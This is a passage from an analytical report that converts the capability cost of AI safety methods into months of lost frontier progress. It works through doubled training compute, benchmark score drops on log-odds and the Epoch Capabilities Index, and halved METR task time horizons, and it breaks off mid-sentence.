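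Starting a training run earlier can avoid the delay only up to a point. A run that lasts d years and has to finish on a fixed date must use the software and hardware available d years before that date. If software and price-performance together improve at a continuous rate r, the run's effective compute is proportional to d × e^(−rd), which is largest when d = 1/r. Epoch AI's inputs are software progress of 3 times a year and hardware progress of 1.35 times a year, so r is ln(4.05), or 1.40, and the best length is 8.6 months, with an interval of 6.1 to 14.2. Training times have been growing by a factor of 1.4 a year and would reach that length around May 2027 if the trend continued.

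With those inputs, starting a three-month run three months earlier gains a factor of 1.41 in effective compute, which covers about half of the doubling on a logarithmic scale. Epoch AI's more recent guess of tenfold software progress, combined with the newer hardware figure of 1.49, reduces the best run length to 4.4 months. Starting three months earlier then gains only 2 percent, because the developer commits to a training recipe three months older.

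Taking the chips from experiments keeps the run on schedule but slows the research that the next model depends on. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) has a simple model of this:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here A is the efficiency multiplier from better algorithms and E is the compute used for experiments. The exponent λ sets how strongly research depends on experiments, while β sets how much harder new ideas become to find. Suppose a company uses half of its chips for experiments, then moves a tenth of all its chips from experiments to the safety method for ninety days. Experiments lose a fifth of their compute. If λ is 1, research runs 20 percent slower and the company loses 18 days of software progress. If λ is 0.5, it loses nine or ten days.

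The loss is even smaller for a run of 10^26 FLOP. At $2 an hour, Anthropic's spending would rent about 2.3 million H100s, and the extra 32,000 chips are 1.4 percent of that total. If half of the total goes to experiments, the company loses two or three days even with λ at 1.

Some evidence suggests that λ is low, at least for pretraining. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett catalogued 36 innovations behind Meta's LLaMA 3 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 and estimated the compute used to develop each. Barnett concluded that compute caps alone would be unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. But the compute requirements of the more compute-intensive innovations double every year, so this conclusion may be less true of the innovations behind current models.

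Outsiders usually can't tell which work would lose chips. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies publish how they allocate compute. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports that safety work used about 6 percent of Anthropic's research compute in one week of July. If research gets half of Anthropic's compute spending, that 6 percent comes to about $1.2 billion a year, more than eight times the cost of the extra 10^26 FLOP.

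The last option is to wait until better software halves the requirement. This needs no additional chips, but the developer earns nothing from the model in the meantime. It is the slowest option if the lower estimates of software progress are right, taking 7.6 months at threefold annual progress, compared with 3.6 months at tenfold. Waiting for cheaper hardware alone would take 21 months.

Doubling the training compute causes almost no delay when the run is small compared with the developer's total compute and the extra work can be done in parallel. But a developer that can double the run for the safer model could also have doubled it for the ordinary one, and a rival without the safety method may do so. The safer model is therefore still 3.1 months behind the strongest model the developer could have trained, though it may not be behind the one it would actually have trained. The second comparison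 is the relevant one if the developer was going to use the extra chips for other work anyway, for instance because larger models cost too much to serve. Recent statements from Anthropic suggest that this is common.

### Frontier models trained with fewer than 10^26 operations

On December 4, 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that outsiders tend to overestimate how much compute the company uses for training. Most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP, and some took considerably less. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, McCandlish attributed a large part of the recent gains to better algorithms and said that progress may speed up without much larger runs as AI takes over more of the algorithm research.

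Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, made a similar case on the same day in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Another Chinese report, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), gives the argument in more detail. Kaplan thinks algorithmic progress now dominates capability growth, and that a developer might stay at the frontier without any single run above 10^26 FLOP, even if it did nothing to slow its own research. He still calls compute perhaps the most important resource in AI development, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning use so much of it.

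If the trend for the largest training runs points to 5 × 10^27 FLOP and frontier models use less than 10^26, the two differ by a factor of more than fifty. This gap seems to cast doubt on a formula that assumes training runs grow fivefold a year.

The error in the lag depends on which part of g is wrong. If Anthropic's runs have stopped growing and its software improves threefold a year, g is 3 and a doubled requirement causes a lag of 7.6 months. But frontier capability would then be improving much more slowly than the old estimates implied, and nobody reports that. Epoch AI's capability index has risen faster since late 2024 than it did before. If the runs have stopped growing, it is more likely that software has improved by more than threefold a year. Many estimates of software progress start with the total improvement and subtract the part that extra compute explains, so overestimating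 the growth of compute leads to underestimating the growth of software. If the total is 15 and compute contributes 2.5 instead of 5, software contributes 6 instead of 3, and if compute contributes nothing, software contributes all 15. The lag is 3.1 months in every case because the total is the same.

Waiting makes up the doubled requirement sooner, since software progress alone might supply the missing factor of two in three months. Adding chips becomes cheap because the training runs are small. The safety method's effect on research matters more, because research now produces most of the progress. *My picture of the present in AI* puts algorithmic progress at perhaps 60 or 80 percent of the total. If compute grows fivefold a year, a 60 percent share means software progress of about 11 times a year, close to Epoch AI's best guess. An 80 percent share would mean more than 600 times a year,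 which is implausibly high, so either the share is lower or compute is growing more slowly. If compute grows 2.5 times a year, an 80 percent share means software progress of 39 times a year, which is high but still inside Epoch AI's interval.

The statements also cover only "most" models, so they allow for exceptions. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, noted that the figure includes post-training, so Anthropic did not get under the threshold by leaving reinforcement learning out of the count. But Vladimir Nesov, who estimates the size of training runs from public information, replied that the largest models, Mythos and Fable, may well have used more than 10^26 FLOP, and probably Opus 5.5 too. Nesov uses 3 × 10^26 FLOP as a possible figure for Fable 5 and guesses 1.5 × 10^27 for the model that Anthropic will start training in January 2027. If those guesses are right, Anthropic's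 largest runs are still growing about fivefold at each step, and only the runs for its smaller models have stayed small.

McCandlish also does not know how much compute other companies use. Anthropic believes that it trains more efficiently than its competitors, so their runs may be larger. Epoch AI did find, however, that GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5, because OpenAI concentrated on post-training a smaller model. Epoch AI expected GPT-6 to reverse that. A company's run size can fall for one generation and then jump, so a lag calculated from the average growth rate will be some weeks too long or too short, depending on when the safety method arrives.

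A count of operations in the final run also misses compute that the developer used elsewhere. Nesov suspects that Opus 4.8 learned partly from a larger Mythos model. If a safety method also doubles the larger model's training compute, counting only the final run understates the increase. Converting a penalty into months therefore requires knowing whether "twice the training compute" covers the final run, the models it learned from, or all the experiments along the way. The doubling is likely to be cheap only if it applies to the final run alone.

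California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both use 10^26 FLOP as the threshold for their main safety obligations. A safety method that doubles a training run from 6 × 10^25 to 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP would push the model over that threshold, so a small developer could face more paperwork for a safer model than for a less safe one. Since June 2026, Anthropic has proposed lowering the threshold to 10^25 FLOP, which would remove the problem for runs of this size.

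### What the lost factor of two is worth

*What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*, a post by the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, gives a rough estimate of how much worse a three-month lag would make the developer's model at the work. The estimate applies to systems that already match top human professionals. Like the formula here, the post assumes that effective compute grows about 15-fold a year.

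The post proposes that each tenfold gain in effective compute could simultaneously give a developer 3 times as many copies of the model, 1.25 times the speed and a 20-fold improvement in rank among human professionals. That improvement would take a system from the level of the 2,000th best software engineer to that of the 100th best. A developer could instead put more of the gain into ability and less into copies.

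A factor of two is 0.301 of a tenfold gain on a logarithmic scale, so each of these numbers is raised to the power 0.301. The penalised developer has 1.39 times fewer copies, each running 1.07 times slower, and its system ranks about 2.5 times lower. Instead of 100 copies of the 100th best engineer, it has 72 copies of the 246th best, working at 94 percent of the speed.

Redwood Research prefers a second scale for most purposes, on which a tenfold gain adds about 1.2 standard deviations of ability within a profession. Losing a factor of two therefore lowers ability by 0.36 standard deviations. In a profession of two million people, a system that drops from 4 to 3.64 standard deviations above the median falls from about 63rd to about 270th. The rank rule would put it at about 155th. The two scales agree fairly well in the middle of the range but diverge at the top, where a developer in a race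 would most want an accurate estimate. Redwood Research thinks the rank rule may be more accurate around the level of the best humans and too pessimistic about progress beyond it.

The estimate of 1.2 standard deviations per tenfold gain in effective compute is very uncertain. It comes partly from exam results, on which GPT-4 scored about one standard deviation above GPT-3.5 with perhaps 10 to 30 times the effective compute. OpenAI's early reasoning models improved by similar amounts from one to the next in coding contests and a mathematics competition. Estimates from other comparisons are much higher, at 2 to 4 standard deviations per tenfold gain from the training of AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays Go, and 2 to 6 from the correlation between brain size and IQ in humans. At 6, doubling compute would add 1.8 standard deviations, though an analogy with brain size is weak evidence about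 language models.

The split between copies and ability also fits software progress better than it fits this penalty. Better algorithms often reduce the compute needed to run a model as well as to train it. A safety method that only increases training compute may leave the finished model's speed and running compute unchanged. The developer would then have as many copies as its rivals, and the whole loss would be in ability. For AI research, that is probably worse than having fewer copies, because the best researchers at an AI company get far more out of a given amount of compute than the median ones.

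## A ten percent drop on a benchmark

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, and a model's score is usually the percentage it gets right. When a developer reports that a safety measure lowers a score by ten percent, this can mean three things. Suppose the model scores 80 percent without the measure. If it loses ten percentage points, it scores 70 with the measure. If it loses a tenth of its score, it scores 72. If it makes a tenth more errors, its error rate rises from 20 to 22 percent, and it scores 78.

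The largest of these losses is five times the smallest. For a developer whose compute keeps growing, switching between estimates of software progress changed the wait by a factor of only about three, so misreading "ten percent drop" can cause a larger error than choosing the wrong growth rate.

To convert any of the three into months, the developer has to know how fast the best models are improving on the same benchmark. For example, one of Epoch AI's tests asks models to reason about photos of half-built IKEA furniture. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page reports that scores on this test rose from 28 to 80 percent in ten months. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now tell you exactly where you screwed up* (gen-ai.news, 2026) dates the 28 percent score to November 2025 and attributes the 80 percent score to GPT-6 Astra.

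The simplest conversion assumes steady progress between the two scores. A rise of 52 points in ten months is 5.2 points a month, so a loss of 10 points equals 1.9 months of progress, wherever on the scale it occurs. A loss of 8 points equals 1.5 months, and a loss of 2 points equals 12 days.

### The S-shaped curve and log-odds

The score can't rise in a straight line for long, because at 5.2 points a month it would pass 100 percent within four months. It follows an S-shaped curve when plotted against ability, rising fastest in the middle of the range because most questions are moderately difficult and only a few are very easy or very hard.

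Ho and colleagues describe the S with a logistic curve:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is a slope that depends on how widely the questions vary in difficulty. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50 percent. If the questions are all about equally hard, α is large and the score rises sharply over a narrow range of capability.

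The log-odds of a score p is ln(p / (1 − p)), where p / (1 − p) is the ratio of right answers to wrong ones. For the curve above, this equals α(C − D), which is linear in C. If the capability of the best models rises steadily, their log-odds do too, and the lag in months is the log-odds lost divided by the log-odds gained per month. The developer doesn't need to know α or D, because D cancels when one log-odds is subtracted from another and α cancels in the division.

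Scores on the IKEA test rose from 28 to 80 percent in ten months. In log-odds, that is a rise from −0.944 to 1.386, a gain of 2.331, or 0.233 a month. A fall from 80 to 70 percent loses 0.539, which equals 2.3 months of progress at that pace. The table applies the same pace to all three meanings of a ten percent drop, from starting scores of 80 and 95 percent.

| Meaning of "ten percent" | New score, from 80 | Months lost | New score, from 95 | Months lost |
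|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten percentage points | 70 | 2.3 | 85 | 5.2 |
| A tenth of the score | 72 | 1.9 | 85.5 | 5.0 |
| A tenth more errors | 78 | 0.5 | 94.5 | 0.4 |

The fall from 95 to 85 percent corresponds to more than twice as many months of progress as the fall from 80 to 70, although the straight line gives 1.9 months for both. The curve's slope is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the score, so the curve flattens near the top. One point therefore represents 3.4 times as much ability at 95 percent as at 80, and 16 times as much at 99.

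The last row hardly changes because, near the top of the scale, making a tenth more errors lowers the odds of a correct answer by a factor of about 1.1 whatever the exact score, and the lag settles at about 0.4 months. A developer whose model scores above 90 percent would therefore do better to state the penalty as a ratio of error rates than as a loss of points.

The pace of progress has to be measured on the benchmark in question. GPQA Diamond is a set of graduate-level science questions with four possible answers each. By Epoch AI's figures, GPT-4o scored 49 percent on it in August 2024 and Grok 4 scored 87 percent in July 2025. That is a gain of 0.175 in log-odds a month, so a fall from 80 to 70 percent equals 3.1 months of progress instead of 2.3. These scores are old, and GPQA Diamond may have little room left at the top, but they show how much the pace can differ. The IKEA test may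 be at the fast end. Epoch AI's *RIP classic benchmarks* reports an impression that visual and spatial reasoning still lags behind reasoning about text but is growing rapidly from its lower base.

Multiple-choice scores also need a correction for guessing. A model that guesses on GPQA Diamond gets about 25 percent, so the S-curve starts there instead of at zero. The correction subtracts 25 points from the score and divides by 0.75 before taking the log-odds. It barely changes the estimate for a fall from 80 to 70 percent, which becomes 2.9 months. For a fall from 40 to 30 percent, it raises the estimate from 2.5 months to 6, because a model that scores 30 percent is doing only slightly better than chance.

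### Noise, and scores near the ceiling

The IKEA test has only 60 photos, from three furniture builds. If each photo is an independent trial, a score of 80 percent has a standard error of about 5 points, so the true score could easily be anywhere from 70 to 90 percent. Including the errors in both the 28 and 80 percent scores turns the 2.3-month estimate into a range of about 1.7 to 3.6 months. The real range is probably wider, because photos of the same build are not independent.

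Noise makes it even harder to establish that a penalty exists. With 60 questions for each model, the difference between scores of 80 and 70 has a standard error of about 8 points, so a ten-point drop could well be luck. To have a four-in-five chance of detecting that drop, a developer would have to ask each model about 290 questions. Detecting a fall from 80 to 78, which is a tenth more errors, would take about 6,500. Giving both models the same questions reduces the number needed. Repeating the test does too, because a model often answers the same question differently from one run to the next, but repetition can't make up for having too few questions.

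The test setup can matter more than either. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar interactive puzzles. Digital Matters' *GPT-6 Astra Scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that the model scored 99.9 percent with OpenAI's own harness (the software that connects a model to a test) and 62.7 percent with a neutral one. A developer that compared a safer model in one harness with an ordinary model in the other would mostly be measuring the difference between the harnesses.

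A benchmark is saturated when the best models get nearly everything right, and in 2026 benchmarks saturate fast. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement reports scores of 98 percent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, and 100 percent on ExploitBench, a security test. The log-odds of 100 percent is infinite, so the conversion gives no answer for that score. For scores just below 100 percent, its answers are not credible. A fall from 99.9 to 99 percent loses 2.31 in log-odds, almost exactly as much as the IKEA scores gained in ten months.

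With so few errors left, each one changes the estimate a lot. On a 60-photo test at the IKEA pace, getting one more photo wrong is equivalent to losing 13 days of progress at 80 percent accuracy and 40 days at 95 percent.

Errors in the answer key also complicate the conversion, because they put the real ceiling below 100. If 4 percent of a benchmark's answers are wrong, a perfect model would score 96, and a model at 95 is almost perfect. Measuring the log-odds against a ceiling of 96 turns the fall from 95 to 85 into ten months instead of five. Few developers know their benchmarks' error rates that precisely.

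A saturated benchmark can also hide a penalty. If the ordinary model has much more ability than it needs to answer every question, the safer model can be considerably less capable and still get the same score. The conversion works best for scores between perhaps 20 and 80 percent, and a developer can usually find a harder benchmark on which its model scores in that range.

### How the Epoch Capabilities Index is built

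The ECI avoids saturation by combining many benchmarks, so newer ones can still distinguish between models when scores on older ones approach the maximum. It adapts item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates test takers' ability and question difficulty at the same time. The ECI treats each whole benchmark as one question and a model's percentage score as the answer.

In their *Rosetta Stone* paper, Ho and colleagues collected 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They left out models with results on three benchmarks or fewer. They then fitted a capability for each model, and a difficulty and slope for each benchmark, that together best reproduced the scores through the logistic curve. The method doesn't require every model to have been run on every benchmark. A model from 2023 and one from 2026 may have no benchmark in common, but they can still be compared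 through models from the years between that share some benchmarks with each.

The scores alone don't determine the scale, because adding the same number to every capability and difficulty leaves the predictions unchanged, as does doubling both while halving every slope. The paper sets the scale by giving one benchmark, WinoGrande, an older test of common-sense reasoning, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. The published ECI instead sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. In the paper's units, these models have capabilities of 1.81 and 2.65. The difference of 0.84 units corresponds to 20 ECI points, so one unit is about 23.8 points.

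In a 2026 analysis of the index, with data up to September 1, Epoch AI fitted two straight lines to the models that set a record on release. The best reasoning models (those trained to work through a problem at length before answering) have gained 14 points a year since September 2024. Non-reasoning models gained 6 points a year between GPT-4 in 2023 and GPT-4.5 in early 2025. Epoch AI later put the pace of the frontier at 16.6 points a year.

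| Points lost on the ECI | Months at 14 a year | Months at 16.6 a year | Months at 6 a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 2.6 | 2.2 | 6.0 |
| 5 | 4.3 | 3.6 | 10.0 |

A single line fitted to all the frontier models in the *Rosetta Stone* paper rises by about 13 ECI points a year. If the fit allows one change in slope, the rate rises from 8.4 to 16.4 points a year in April 2024. The choice between 14 and 16.6 points a year therefore depends mainly on the start date, and it changes the time equivalent of a three-point penalty by less than two weeks.

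It matters more whether progress really sped up in 2024, and the index alone is weaker evidence of that than the graph suggests. Ho and colleagues tested their method for detecting accelerations on simulated data that contained none, and it reported one 38 percent of the time on average. Epoch AI has since found a similar speed-up of 40 percent in METR's time horizons, which it dates to October 2024. But Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* warns that progress may not have sped up in the same way on tasks whose answers are hard to check, because reinforcement learning works best where a computer can mark the result. If a safety measure mainly damages a skill of this kind, such as giving good advice, the slower pace in the last column could be more accurate.

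Individual scores are also uncertain by several points. The 90 percent interval for GPT-5.5 Pro, which set a record in April 2026, runs from 159.0 to 164.9, a range equal to about five months of progress at 14 points a year. To detect a penalty of two or three points, a developer would have to run both versions of its model on the same benchmarks in the same harness, so that much of the error is the same for both.

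### From a benchmark to the index

If the developer has tested the safer model on only one benchmark, it can still estimate the loss in ECI points:

ECI points lost = 23.8 × (log-odds lost) / α

Each benchmark has its own slope α. WinoGrande's is 1 by definition, so a fall from 80 to 70 percent, a loss of 0.539 in log-odds, lowers a model's ECI by 12.8 points. At 14 points a year, that is 11 months of frontier progress. This is a big drop in ability. According to the formula, a model scoring 80 percent on WinoGrande has an ECI of about 120, near Claude 2, and one scoring 70 percent has an ECI of about 107, near Meta's LLaMA-33B.

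For other benchmarks, two models with known capabilities are enough to estimate a rough slope. In the paper, GPT-4o has an estimated capability of 1.77 and Grok 4 has 2.51. Their GPQA Diamond scores differ by 1.94 in log-odds, and dividing that by the 0.74 difference in capability gives a slope of 2.6. For the IKEA test, the best ECI score rose from about 153 to 166, or 0.55 units, over the same ten months, which gives a slope of 4.3.

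| Benchmark | Slope | ECI points lost, 80 to 70 percent | Months at 14 a year | Months at 16.6 a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WinoGrande | 1.0 | 12.8 | 11.0 | 9.3 |
| GPQA Diamond | 2.6 | 4.9 | 4.2 | 3.5 |
| IKEA assembly | 4.3 | 3.0 | 2.6 | 2.2 |

A ten-point drop from the same starting score can represent less than three months of frontier progress or most of a year, depending on the benchmark. WinoGrande scores rise slowly with ability, so a ten-point drop there reflects a much larger loss of ability than the same drop on the IKEA test.

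The GPQA Diamond figure is also higher than the 3.1 months calculated directly from the benchmark's own rate of improvement. The eleven months between GPT-4o and Grok 4 include the arrival of reasoning models, when the index rose faster than 14 points a year. The direct method assumes that this faster pace continues, while converting through the index averages it over two years. The longer trend seems safer for estimating a penalty in late 2026.

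Converting through the index assumes that the safety measure reduces ability in general. If it only hurts performance on science questions, the model has lost less than 4.9 points of overall ability, and the formula overstates the loss. A single benchmark can't show whether the damage is general. Ho and colleagues found that the scores their method predicts typically differ from the actual scores by about ten points, so a model can easily score ten points below expectation on one test without being weaker overall. Much of that error should cancel in a comparison of the same model before and after a safety measure, but some of it comes from how the model was trained, which the safety measure changes.

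### Ten percent of the index

A developer might also report that its safer model scores "ten percent lower on the ECI". This has no meaning, because the scale has no true zero. Ten percent of a score of 160 is 16 points, or nearly 14 months of progress at 14 points a year. In the paper's original units, the same model scores 3.07, and ten percent of that is 0.307 units, which equals 7.3 ECI points, or a little over six months. If Epoch AI had set the scale's two anchors at 1,030 and 1,050, ten percent would have meant more than seven years for the same model.

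Differences on the ECI don't have this problem, because moving the zero doesn't change them, and changing the size of the unit rescales both them and the annual trend by the same factor. A penalty on the index should always be stated in points, along with the pace in points per year from the same version of the index.

### Do equal steps mean equal gains?

A deeper objection applies to the ECI and every other general scale of capability. The conversion treats a step from 130 to 135 as equal to a step from 155 to 160, and critics argue that there is no evidence in the data for this. The Mohs scale of mineral hardness has the same limitation. It ranks minerals by which one scratches which, so diamond at 10 is harder than corundum at 9, but that step is much larger than the one from topaz at 8 to corundum at 9. Psychologists have long had a similar argument about whether the difference in intelligence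 between IQs of 85 and 100 is the same as between 115 and 130.

On the ECI, the size of the steps comes from the logistic curve, which the researchers chose for simplicity. They also tried a straight line that stops at 0 and 100 percent, and it fitted the scores equally well, with an average squared error of 0.0095 against 0.0098 for the logistic curve. So we can't tell from the data whether the fall from 95 to 85 percent on the IKEA test is worth 5.2 months, as the logistic curve implies, or 1.9, as the straight line does. The equal fit may be only weak evidence against the larger figure, because the two curves predict similar scores near the ceiling, where they disagree most about time. Still, the larger figure rests on an assumption about the shape of the curve.

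The choice of benchmarks can also distort the scale. People design benchmarks to separate the models of their day, and many new tests of mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning appeared around 2024, when reasoning models did. If those tests measure exactly what the new models were good at, part of the acceleration from 6 points a year to 14 could come from a change in what the index measures. The logistic model can distinguish improvements in AI models from differences in benchmark design only by assuming that every benchmark follows the same S-shaped curve, apart from its position and slope.

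The objection weakens some uses of the index more than others. A developer can find a lag by looking up when a model first reached the penalised model's score, which requires only that the index rank models correctly. Stretching or squeezing the scale changes the number of points between two models but not their order. Suppose a safety measure would take a model at GPT-6 Astra's level from 166 to 156. GPT-5.3 Codex was the first to reach 156, in early February 2026, about seven months before GPT-6 Astra. Dividing the ten points by the trend does depend on the scale's spacing, and gives 8.6 months at 14 points a year or 7.2 months at 16.6.

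The two methods don't always agree. Epoch AI described the gap between open and closed models in early 2026 as four months or 8 ECI points, but at 14 points a year, 8 points would be almost seven months. New records sometimes come months apart and raise the score by several points at once, so one company's release schedule can shift the date from the list by weeks. The trend line smooths this out, but it needs equal steps. A careful developer would calculate both and treat a large difference as a warning.

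Looking up the date also doesn't help with forecasts, because a developer estimating a delay must assume that the trend will continue on the same scale to a level no model has reached. The index's trend has continued so far. The line fitted to reasoning models released up to June 2026 reaches about 166 in mid-September, which matches GPT-6 Astra's score.

Other checks also support the index. When Ho and colleagues refitted the model a hundred times with benchmarks dropped at random, the frontier nearly always advanced by 10 to 15 ECI points a year. They also checked whether companies were tuning their models to the tests. Models scored 2.9 points higher on benchmarks that companies advertise than on others, equivalent to about two months of progress, but the difference could have been chance. The index also explains 85 percent of the variation in the logarithm of the length of software task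 that models can complete, while the median for single benchmarks is 62 percent.

Even the order of models can change between versions of the index. Epoch AI scored Gemini 3 Pro at 154.0 and GPT-5.2 at 152.0 in an earlier version, but in the September 2026 version GPT-5.2 leads by 153.3 to 153.1. The models hadn't changed, but new results and new benchmarks had moved the estimates. Comparing a safer model's score from one version with an ordinary model's score from another could therefore add or remove more than a month from the estimated penalty.

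The order also depends on the type of work. Lee gives a separate index for each field in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. GPT-6 Astra leads by two points overall and scores 170 in mathematics, but its score of 164 in software engineering is three points behind Claude Fable 5.1. A company worried mainly about falling behind in automated AI research should look up its lag on the software index.

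None of these scales measures useful work directly. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks that Epoch AI's own staff do. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest ECI scores, but neither met Epoch AI's standard for an employee. A safety measure that lowers a model's score by three points might make no difference to tasks the model already does easily or can't yet do at all, but a considerable difference to tasks it can only just manage.

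## A halved task time horizon

A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it completes half the time. To find it, METR times skilled programmers, machine learning engineers and security specialists on self-contained tasks, then gives the same tasks to the model. Suppose a safety method reduces a model's horizon from four hours to two. That 50 percent loss sets the model back by a similar number of months to a ten-point drop on a benchmark, even though it sounds far worse.

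### One halving, one doubling time

According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the human time for most tasks is the geometric mean of the times people took in successful attempts. Each AI model attempts each task six times. METR then fits a logistic curve in which the model's chance of success falls as the logarithm of the human time rises. The model's horizon is the human time at which this curve crosses 50 percent.

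The horizon measures how long tasks take people, not how long the model works, and models usually finish several times faster. A model with a two-hour horizon can have better or worse than even odds on a particular two-hour task. GPT-5, which had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

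Horizons have grown exponentially. If the frontier's horizon is H today and doubles every T months, it was H/2 exactly T months ago, so a model with half the horizon is one doubling time behind. For a penalised horizon H′ of any size,

**months = T × log₂(H / H′).**

Only the ratio counts, so a fall from forty hours to twenty costs as much as a fall from four to two.

METR (2026) re-estimated the trend in January with a larger set of tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports a doubling time of 3.6 months for November. The table converts three penalties into months at each rate.

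| Period behind the trend | Doubling time | Horizon halved | Horizon a quarter shorter | Horizon a tenth shorter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 6.4 months | 81 days | 30 days |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 4.3 months | 54 days | 20 days |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 2.9 months | 37 days | 14 days |
| November 2026 update | 3.6 months | 3.6 months | 45 days | 17 days |

Other fits to the January data give about four months for models from 2024 and 2025 together, and about three for 2025 alone. These short periods contain few models, so moving the start date changes the answer by weeks. The choice of tasks also affects the answer. When METR went from 170 tasks to 228, its time horizon estimates for two versions of GPT-4 dropped by 35 and 57 percent, while GPT-5's rose by 55 percent. These changes shortened the doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131, so a halving came to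 represent 34 fewer days of progress although the models had not changed.

The fastest rates may also be slightly too fast for today's models. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) refitted METR's data without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. In the refit, difficulty hardly rises between about 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Frontier models crossed most of that easier range in 2024. By METR's estimates, the horizon rose from about 5 minutes for GPT-4o in May 2024 to about 60 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, doubling every 2.6 months. It then reached 320 minutes with Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, doubling every 3.7 months. Two pairs of models are thin evidence, but they suggest a doubling time closer to four months than three for models whose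 horizons are now measured in hours or days.

### Models that outgrow the tasks

METR's January task set had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but only 5 of them had measured human completion times. The other 26 had estimated times. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95 percent interval from 5.3 to 66. The ends of that interval are 3.6 doublings apart, or about thirteen months of progress at the November rate. In May 2026, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with that task set.

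Errors in the human task times affect the doubling time less than they affect the horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for such errors, including failed attempts and tasks that nobody completed. Doubling times changed by less than 10 percent in every variation, while a systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. This suits the conversion, which needs only the doubling time and a ratio of two horizons. If METR gave its longest tasks to its most skilled people, which remains untested, the recorded times for those tasks are too short and the true doubling time could be different.

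METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out on November 20. According to Faisal, it reports that GPT-6 Astra completes tasks that take a person about a work week, on a new set that includes much longer tasks, though most of the human times are still estimates. METR also added tasks that require judgement, such as designing an evaluation that METR itself could use, but none of the models' designs was good enough. There are too few of these tasks to estimate a doubling time, so if a safety method mainly harms judgement, nobody can yet convert that harm into months of progress.

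### Barry's bridge from the capability index

When METR's tasks cannot measure a model's time horizon, one alternative is to predict it from a capability index. Anthropic publishes an internal version of the ECI that adds its own benchmarks to the public ones. In *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI*, Barry, a statistical consultant, read the scores off a chart and fitted a straight line relating the logarithm of METR's horizons to the index. For the 50 percent horizon, R² (the share of the variation the line explains) was above 0.99.

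Barry's line predicted a horizon of 18.8 hours for Claude Opus 4.7 and 40.3 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, two Anthropic models from the spring of 2026. Opus 4.7's predicted horizon is slightly less than half of Mythos Preview's, so the two models roughly illustrate a halving. At 3.6 months per doubling, the difference equals about four months of progress.

An R² of 0.99 leaves a typical error of about a tenth of the spread among the models, but it probably makes the mapping look better than it is, because any two quantities that rise steadily over the same series of releases will line up closely. Ho and colleagues had found a looser relationship on the public ECI, which explained 85 percent of the variation. Nobody could check the prediction for Mythos Preview either, because METR's longest task at the time was 30 hours. Anthropic also first fixed its scale to the wrong one of two models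 called Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so scores from before and after the correction are not comparable.

Points on the public index, ECI, can be roughly converted into doublings of the task time horizon. The frontier gains 14 to 16.6 ECI points a year, and the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, or 3.3 times a year, so one doubling corresponds to between four and five points. A safety measure that lowers a model's score by three points would then shorten its horizon by 34 to 39 percent. A developer could use this conversion to describe an index penalty in terms of tasks, but not to independently check the penalty in months, because the conversion is calculated from both trends.

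### Success half the time, or four times in five

METR also reports an 80 percent horizon, the task length at which a model succeeds four times in five. Barry predicted 80 percent horizons of 2.6 hours for Opus 4.7 and 5.5 hours for Mythos Preview, about a seventh of the 50 percent figures. Because the 80 percent horizon is much shorter, METR can still measure it for models whose 50 percent horizon is too long to measure.

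A penalty that makes every task harder to the same degree shifts the whole success curve towards shorter tasks. The 50 and 80 percent horizons halve together, and since METR finds similar trends for the two, each halving equals about the same number of months of progress. The sevenfold gap between the horizons means that success falls gradually as tasks get longer. On a task that the ordinary model completes 80 percent of the time, the penalised model succeeds 71 percent of the time, so failures rise from 20 to 29 percent. A user who has to check every result might notice the extra failures more than the shorter horizon.

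The shallow curve also makes a halving hard to detect. Halving the time horizon lowers the success rate by at most 12 percentage points at any task length, or fewer than four successes across METR's 31 long tasks.

Other penalties change the shape of the curve. Suppose a safety monitor wrongly stops one task in ten, whatever its length. Every success rate falls to nine tenths of what it was, and the new curve crosses 50 and 80 percent at shorter lengths:

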